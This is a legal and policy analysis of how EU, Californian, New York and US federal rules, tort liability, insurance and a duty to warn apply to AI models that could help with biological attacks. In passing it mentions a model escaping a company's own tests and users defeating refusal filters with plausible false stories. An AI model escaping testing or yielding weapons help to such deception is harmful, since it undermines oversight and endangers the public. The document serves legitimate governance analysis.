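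Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a company's own tests. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. This matters for biology because a developer may keep its most capable model for its own scientists, who could misuse it or cause an accident while using it.

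A European Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"). A recall would work for a hosted model but not for downloaded weights.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers well. The experts who led work on the Code's safety chapter wanted its AI safety unit to have 100 people. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The office has hired outside help for biology. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the office had chosen it, as part of a group led by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, to develop evaluations of biological threats.

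### GovAI's October recommendations

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, argues that these rules still leave developers too much freedom in how they test for biological risk and what they tell the AI Office. It makes nine recommendations in five priority areas.

GovAI notes that developers have mostly evaluated the version of a model they offer to the general public, although scientists in trusted access programmes may use the same model with weaker safeguards, as with Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. The EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to describe each version and its safeguards, so the AI Office could probably ask for separate biological evaluations of each version without a new law.

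GovAI also wants developers to set up procedures for monitoring biological risk after release, passing worrying findings to the right people and reporting incidents. Anthropic's five cases became public because the company chose to look for them and publish what it found. With clear procedures, the AI Office could tell whether other developers were looking for such cases.

Another priority is to tie each capability threshold to a specific response, much as Panjabi has proposed for the United States. At present a company can announce that a model has crossed a threshold and then decide what to do about it.

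The remaining priorities are standard reports on biological uplift and on how well safeguards resist misuse. Officials now have to compare companies that use different tests, comparison groups and ways of presenting results. A common format would help, but it could not make a small trial like Reflection's informative.

Some of these changes depend on new guidance or a revised Code. GovAI is also connected to the regulator it advises. The announcement *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* names it as a subcontractor in the group working for the AI Office. This gives GovAI useful knowledge of what the office needs, and perhaps an interest in more evaluation work.

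### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, then amended it to resemble California's law.

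| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million | As in California |
| Biological harm | Enabling attacks or accidents, with no minimum number of victims | Expert-level help with a weapon, contributing to over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | As in California |
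| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The company's safety framework and a report on each new model | As in California |
| Time to report an incident | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

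SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it uses outside evaluators, but the law does not prescribe a level of safety. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework. This makes voluntary promises binding, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

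Both state laws require developers to disclose more to the public than EU law does, but EU law gives its regulator more evidence and much stronger powers. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the EU's maximum fine is roughly 15 times California's maximum for a single violation. For the largest developers, it would be thousands of times as large.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can easily find without an AI model. This sensibly focuses the definition on uplift, but after an attack, a company could argue that every piece of its model's advice was already on the internet. The definition also requires a weapon, so it might not cover an accidental release of a dangerous virus by a well-meaning hobbyist who followed an AI model's advice, even if hundreds of people fell ill.

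### Federal promises and pending bills

No federal law requires American developers to assess their models for biological risk. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for giving the government early access to new models and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used its binding export-control powers against two Anthropic models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Developers therefore have reason to worry about how the government might respond if they decline a voluntary request, and no published standard specifies which biological test results would prompt it to act.

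The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company that misses that deadline breaks no law. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may at first have to judge each company by its own rules. The accord could still improve biological safety if the auditors see the evidence behind a company's risk assessments.

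Congress has several stricter proposals. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reported. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligent AI. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. These proposals, like the DNA screening bills, will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January.

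### One prohibited answer under both systems

Suppose a large American developer offers a model in Europe and the United States. A small company builds a laboratory assistant on it without changing the model, and a university subscribes. A researcher asks the assistant for help making a virus more dangerous, which the developer's rules forbid, and gets a full answer. The table lists the duties the AI laws impose, assuming the developer has signed the Code and New York's law is in force.

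| Party | Before, in the EU | Before, in California and New York | After, in the EU | After, in California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Assess and reduce the biological risk, arrange outside evaluation, report to the AI Office, inform the assistant's maker | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on the model | Reconsider the risk assessment; report any serious harm | Report harm on a catastrophic scale |
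| Assistant's maker | Make clear to users that they are dealing with AI | None | No biological duty; may alert the AI Office | None |
| University | No biological duty | None | No biological duty | None |
| Researcher | No biological duty | None | No biological duty | None |

Other rules fill some of the empty cells in the table. European law requires a laboratory to assess the risks before it works with genetically modified microbes. In the United States, the July 2026 research policy applies if the university receives federal life sciences funding. A DNA supplier may have screening duties. The researcher commits a crime by knowingly developing a biological weapon. Contracts between the parties may add obligations. None of the AI laws in the table gives injured people a right to compensation, so any compensation depends on civil liability.

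If the researcher does nothing with the answer, the event is a near miss under the Code. The developer has no fixed deadline for reporting it, but must update its report to the AI Office if the answer seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. One answer might be a fluke, but a method that defeats the filter every time would clearly require an update. In California, the developer would have nothing to report. The attorney general could still act if the developer had broken its own framework, for example by ignoring alerts it had promised to review.

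If the researcher makes the virus and one person dies, the developer must send the AI Office an initial report within ten days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one. California's law would probably not require a report, because a single death from a user's misuse is far below its catastrophic threshold.

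If 60 people fall seriously ill in an attack, all three laws apply. The developer would have to report it to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to the EU within 15 days (ten if anyone died). California's 24-hour rule applies when a reportable incident puts people in imminent danger, so it may not cover a developer that sees a user preparing an attack.

All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. If the assistant's maker has a no-retention agreement with the developer, the developer may have no record of the conversation. The EU's ten-day deadline might then never start, even though the maker could have the full exchange and the customer's name.

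### How little the laws require of deployers

The maker of the laboratory assistant is well placed to notice misuse because it deals with the university and can see what the researchers ask. Yet neither the EU nor the two states require it to check its customers for biological risk, keep records of suspicious requests or warn the developer. The EU imposes stricter duties on products in listed "high-risk" areas such as employment and law enforcement, but biological research is not listed. The Act also exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so it may not apply to a specialised laboratory assistant at all.

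Lawmakers had reasons to place these duties on model developers. Thousands of small companies build products on other firms' models, and most could not run a biological evaluation. Only the developer can change the model. But a duty to know their customers and pass on serious concerns would not require these companies to do either. The businesses whose no-retention accounts carried the chikungunya platform's traffic could have met such a duty.

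The EU already has part of a reporting system. The Code requires developers to tell downstream companies where they can report serious incidents, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened its own channel for them. A narrow rule could make reporting compulsory for companies that sell AI products to biology laboratories, and cover strong suspicions of weapons work as well as completed harm. It would affect far fewer businesses than a rule for everyone who builds on a model.

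Until such a rule exists, developers can impose the duty by contract, as OpenAI does in its biology programme. The AI Office would then learn of the misuse only if the developer reported it. A company that runs downloaded weights may also have no contract with the developer beyond a licence.

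## Who would pay: strict liability, negligence and a duty to warn

The AI laws do not compensate victims, so people who fell ill in a biological attack that involved an AI model would have to rely on tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people sue whoever harmed them. No biological attack made possible by an AI model is publicly known, so no court has had to decide who would pay for one.

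The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a draft bill that any American state could adopt, written by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would make the largest AI developers pay for catastrophes their models cause, however careful they had been, whereas existing law requires victims to prove much more.

### What victims have to prove now

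The ordinary rule is negligence. A victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant failed to take it, and that this failure caused their injury. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, considers this the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*).

Reasonable care depends partly on what others in the industry do. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts usually treat a breach of a safety law or of common industry practice as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that released a capable model without a biological classifier, when its main rivals all had one, would therefore have a weak defence against a negligence claim. Obeying every regulation helps a defendant but does not guarantee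 that it will win.

Causation is harder to prove. Besides linking the model's answers to the attack, victims would have to show that the developer's carelessness made a difference. If the developer had skipped a week of biological testing, victims would have to prove that the tests would have revealed the weakness and that the developer would have fixed it. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For instance, when a manufacturer has failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have followed a warning.

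The attacker's crime can also break the chain of causation. Courts tend to treat misuse by a third party as an "intervening cause" that frees the defendant from liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI developers could hardly call biological attacks unforeseeable, since they publish thresholds for this danger and test their models against them. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, because they thought such liability would be bad for society or too hard to administer. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they do over guns, so the result could depend on where the victims sue.

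### Why judges are unlikely to go further

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* explains that blasting with dynamite is the standard example because debris may land somewhere unexpected even when the crew is careful. The Pirbright farmers relied on a related English rule when they sued over the escaped virus.

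Judges seldom add to the list of activities that carry strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that courts probably won't impose it on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. The rule for these activities also generally applies to whoever uses a dangerous thing, not whoever sold it, so it covers the blasting crew but not the dynamite factory. An influential summary of American tort law excludes any activity in common use, and Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI abilities to become common.

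Courts have been reluctant to impose strict liability even when the activity was research on viruses. Several people who caught Covid-19 or lost relatives to it sued EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, on the disputed theory that the virus came from a laboratory there. A New York judge dismissed one of these cases in February 2024, reasoning that laboratory accidents are rare, reasonable care can remove the risk, and the research is extremely valuable. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a brief in the appeal because it feared that this reasoning would protect even grossly irresponsible experiments. It wants strict liability for work on potential pandemic pathogens in laboratories whose biosafety level is too low.

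Other rulings gave narrower reasons. A New York appeals court held that merely funding the research was not abnormally dangerous, since the defendants had no control over the laboratory (decision reproduced by FindLaw). In *Heath v. EcoHealth* (2025), a federal appeals court found that EcoHealth owed no duty to a man who had died of the disease, citing the need to avoid unlimited liability to an indeterminate group of people. An AI developer controls its model much more closely than EcoHealth controlled the laboratory, so the New York court's reason might not protect it. The concern about unlimited liability could, because almost anyone could be a victim of a pandemic.

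### What the model bill would change

The bill would settle the matter by declaring the development and release of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous. Victims of a catastrophe would no longer have to prove carelessness or a defect in the model. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because only a few companies have the evidence about design and safety choices.

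A harm counts as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths, injuries and property damage from one developer's models can be added up over 12 months. The families of people killed in an attack would have to prove negligence if it killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100.

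Only "frontier" developers would be liable under the bill. These are developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and control a model that can do tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning. The bill would probably not cover genome models like Evo 2, even though they are built for biology.

If several frontier developers contributed to the model, their liability would be "joint and several". Each would owe the victims the full amount, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Suppose one company trained a model, a second greatly improved it, and a court assigned them 75% and 25% of a $2 billion loss. The victims could collect all $2 billion from the first company, which could then claim $500 million from the second. If the second were bankrupt, the first company, rather than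 the victims, would bear the shortfall.

For five years after publishing a model's weights, a developer would be responsible for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one that involved a modified copy. If a developer released weights in January 2027 and someone used a version without safeguards in an attack in 2031, the developer would probably have to pay. The clause gives developers a reason to test versions that have been made more dangerous before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

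Deployers, resellers, cloud companies, ordinary users and accredited universities would be exempt if they are independent of the developer. The exemption applies only to claims under the bill, so a victim could still sue a careless university for negligence, and the attacker would remain liable under ordinary law. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on, so the reimbursement clause in OpenAI's terms for biology research would be unenforceable for claims under the bill.

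The bill is less clear about criminal users, although they matter most in biology. It covers harm "caused by" a frontier model and rules out the defence that the model acted on its own. It doesn't address cases where the model followed a terrorist's instructions and the terrorist then carried out the attack. The institute's summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example of harm, so the institute evidently intends the bill to cover such cases. But a developer could still argue that the attacker was the real cause, and victims would still have to prove that the model helped. A state that adopted the bill should add a sentence on this. Otherwise, the first trial might be mostly about whether a developer is liable for an attack someone else carried out, which the bill was supposed to settle.

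The bill also doesn't say which losses can be recovered after a catastrophe. A restaurant that closed during an outbreak might be unable to recover its losses, as happened to the Pirbright farmers whose animals stayed healthy.

### A $100 billion harm and a $20 billion company

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a biological attack that does $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 2,000 and the expected harm to $50 million. The company ought to take it, because it prevents $50 million of expected harm a year for $30 million.

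But if the company could pay only $20 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment would be $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. The precaution would save the company $10 million and cost it $30 million. A company that cared only about its own money would not take the precaution, even under a rule that made it liable for all the harm. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $60 billion to lose.

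Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability handles the problem worse than negligence does. Under negligence, a jury may find that a company that took the precaution was careful and therefore not liable. If juries always did so, the precaution would save the company the whole $20 million it expected to pay.

| Rule and resources | What the precaution saves the company each year | Does it spend $30 million? |
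|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay $100 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, can pay $20 billion | $10 million | No |
| Negligence, can pay $20 billion, courts never err | $20 million | No |
| Negligence, can pay $20 billion, victims prove carelessness half the time | $10 million | No |
| Strict liability, $20 billion of its own and $80 billion of insurance | $50 million, if the insurer prices the precaution correctly | Yes |

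Negligence works better than strict liability here, but still not well enough. It would lead the company to take a precaution that cost $15 million, and strict liability would not. That advantage disappears if victims can prove carelessness only half the time, and they might succeed less often than that when the company is secretive and the subject is technical.

Negligence has a clearer advantage for precautions that make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. If a precaution cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, strict liability would still ruin the $20 billion company, so the company would save nothing by taking it. Under negligence, it might win its case by showing that it had taken the precaution.

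The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company more reckless after a disaster. A developer that expected to lose a ruinous lawsuit could rush out a risky new model, since success might save it and another disaster would cost it nothing more. Ramakrishnan worries about this "gamble for resurrection" in an industry where companies are already racing each other.

### Insurance, regulation and public funds

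Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay damages than the company could pay alone. An insurer that stood to lose $80 billion would charge less if the company took the precaution, which would give the company a reason to take it. The United States has required nuclear power operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that this would work as smoothly for AI. Insurers normally cap what they will pay, they have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base a price, and they may not be good at judging a developer's safeguards. A cap of $10 billion would raise the saving in the example only from $10 million to $15 million.

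A regulator can order the $30 million precaution and check that it is in place, regardless of what the company could pay after a catastrophe. But the penalty must be large enough to make the company comply. The company in the example is $20 million a year better off without the precaution, so a $1 million fine, California's maximum for a single violation, would not be enough. The regulator must also know which precaution to order, and the companies have most of that knowledge.

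Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation for this reason. Ramakrishnan's 2024 Wall Street Journal article suggested that detailed rules for AI might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. The newer article still prefers negligence to strict liability but calls advance regulation urgent, because highly dangerous abilities are now emerging. It also suggests ways to make liability more effective, such as making a company's directors personally liable for a catastrophe if they had never hired independent experts to investigate the risk. A director with $50 million to lose couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, but would probably take safeguards more seriously.

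Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares liability, the stick, with two alternatives. One of them, the carrot, is immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept outside audits and disclose what they do. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* recommends a version of this for biology, pairing binding safety rules with incentives that include "liability safe harbors" for organisations that have independent audits, thorough adversarial testing and sequence screening. Such protection could persuade companies to accept inspections they would otherwise resist. But a company that has met the conditions has less reason to do more, and van der Merwe and colleagues fear that this kind of protection could freeze safety practices at an early stage. A regulator would therefore need to update the conditions often.

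A no-fault compensation fund pays injured people without requiring them to prove who was to blame. Congress created one for vaccine injuries when unpredictable court awards threatened the supply of vaccines, as Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026) recounts. A fund could pay victims of a biological attack far sooner than a lawsuit could, including those who could never prove that AI had played a part. It would do little to prevent attacks unless developers with weaker safeguards had to pay more into it.

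### What strict liability could cost

The main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a virology feature earns a developer $20 million a year, brings patients and other scientists a further $60 million, and adds $30 million of expected harm. Society is $50 million better off with the feature. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 million on it and switch it off. A court applying negligence could count the wider benefits and find that the developer was right to offer it.

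Defenders of strict liability reply that the government could subsidise useful models. Ramakrishnan thinks a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still gain by blocking each risky answer. The subsidy would have to target particular abilities, and few officials could judge which ones to reward.

The model bill limits this problem by covering only catastrophes, so a developer would have no new reason to refuse ordinary medical questions. This helps less in biology, because catastrophic risk is the reason for most of the filters that already block legitimate virology and protein design, and a developer facing unlimited liability would have a reason to widen them. But a developer's limited assets would weaken that incentive. If the $30 million of expected harm came from a possible $100 billion disaster, a company with $20 billion would expect to pay only $6 million and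 would keep the feature.

Liability can also discourage openness. A developer that studies how its model could help an attacker creates documents that victims may later use in court. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a problem under any rule, but that strict liability makes evidence of causation especially unwelcome to developers, because causation is nearly all that victims still have to prove. Strict liability could even favour releasing models for download, which is riskier than hosting them, because a hosted model leaves the developer records of what an attacker asked and a downloaded one usually does not. Under negligence, choosing the riskier release without a good reason would count against the company. The bill's five-year clause makes developers answerable for downloaded models, but it does not help a victim prove which model the attacker used.

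The clause may also discourage American companies from publishing weights, while Chinese developers, who make the leading open models, would probably be hard to sue. The bill applies to any model that people can access from the state, but a plaintiff who won would struggle to collect from a company with no assets there.

The exemption for deployers is harder to defend. Smaller companies have little ability to test or repair someone else's model, as the institute argues, but deployers can check their customers, and the bill would give them no new reason to do so. In Anthropic's chikungunya case, the businesses with no-retention agreements could have cut off the platform's access. If such a case ended in a catastrophe, the bill would make Anthropic pay in full, exempt those businesses, and void any promise they had made to share the cost. Victims could still sue them for negligence, so they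 would keep some incentive to be careful. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that leading developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

A second draft bill from the Future of Life Institute, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), comes closer to this view. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable for a defective model, each to the extent that its conduct helped cause the harm. Courts would consider whether the company had tested the model for dual-use scientific dangers and whether its safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them. Developers would have to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. For most biological harm this is the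 better draft, because it covers everyone who could have prevented the harm and still makes liability depend on whether the model was reasonably safe. Its weakness is that victims would have to prove that the model was defective.

### The argument over what negligence can reach

Supporters of strict liability think negligence is too narrow a test. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be so large. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that courts will treat AI the same way, examining the developer's precautions but not whether it should have trained and released such a poorly understood system at all.

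Ramakrishnan disagrees, and some case law supports him. Courts have held that a drug company can be negligent merely for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that a developer should not have released a model with a serious biological risk that it did not know how to reduce. The developer would look worse if it argued that nobody could have made the model safer.

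To help victims with evidence, Ramakrishnan proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to put a case before a jury, without further proof of carelessness. A full answer to someone who openly asked for help with a weapon would probably count as a clear malfunction, but an answer to a trained virologist who told a plausible false story probably would not. Specialists worry most about users like the virologist, and in those cases victims would still need to see the developer's tests and internal discussions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers document their safety work systematically, because their current secrecy makes it hard to establish who is liable.

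Both sides assume that the threat of a lawsuit changes what people do. Anderson, Epstein and colleagues (2026) caution in a RAND report, *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?*, that little is known about whether it does so in the life sciences. This uncertainty is a reason not to make liability the only protection against a pandemic.

### Bills and the European directive

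Legislators have so far concentrated on more familiar harms. According to Axios, OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger. Several recent laws and bills respond to such cases. California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court on principles drawn from product liability. A draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. Most victims of a biological attack would never have used the model, so a duty owed only to users would not cover them.

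A new European Union product liability directive takes effect in December 2026 and, Axios reports, will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Claimants will still have to show a defect, which the institute's strict liability bill would not require, and a model that helped a skilled liar might not be defective. It is also unclear whether the directive covers weights that a developer gives away, because Axios mentions only commercial software.

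### The Tarasoff case and a duty to warn

All these rules determine who pays after people are hurt. A duty to warn would apply earlier, when a company sees signs that a user is dangerous.

American law has such a duty for therapists. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told staff that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, if they can reasonably identify that person. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that now impose a duty to warn or protect and 17 that permit therapists to disclose a threat without requiring it.

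Lior proposes a similar but narrow duty for AI companies. If a company's filters flagged a conversation, the company might have to restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities or an emergency contact. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia over disturbing conversations. Staff discussed whether to tell the police but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm. In February 2026, the user carried out a mass shooting in which nine people died, including the user.

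Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and an AI company's staff have less training and know less about the person. In the earlier example of a million biology conversations, a filter raised about 10,000 false alarms and 9.5 real ones, far too many to pass to the police. Suppose human reviewers dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones. The company would then report about 100 honest users and eight or nine malicious ones. That might be tolerable if a report led to a discreet enquiry by someone who understood biology, but not if it led to a raid on a laboratory.

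Privacy is a second objection. An AI company holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than any therapist does. A broad duty could push companies to search all of them and let governments read what they would otherwise need a warrant to see. Lior suggests limiting the duty to conversations that automatic filters have already flagged. Lior also argues that disclosure is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists because privacy rules for software are weak. Lior describes the law accurately, but a scientist with an unpublished vaccine design has much the same interest in confidentiality as a patient.

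The Tarasoff rule does not fit biological misuse neatly, because someone planning to start an epidemic has no particular victim for a company to warn. The company would have to owe its duty to the public, and would meet it by telling a designated authority. Even that would be difficult in cases like Anthropic's five, where nobody could tell whether the scientists meant harm and some worked for their governments. Telling the police in a scientist's own country would be useless if the state had ordered the work, and could endanger the scientist if it had not.

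The case for a duty to warn is strongest for users who openly state a harmful aim, like the ChatGPT users whom OpenAI reportedly suspended but did not report. A rule requiring a report once a trained reviewer confirms a credible threat would cover the most serious of these users and few honest biologists. It should also apply to deployers, who may know the customer's name when the developer does not.

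Lior warns that a duty based on knowledge could tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they have nothing to report. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance, and the Tarasoff ruling covered threats that a therapist should have recognised as well as those the therapist did. Lawmakers could remove the temptation more directly by requiring monitoring for the most capable models and by protecting companies from lawsuits over honest reports, even if the user turns out to be harmless.
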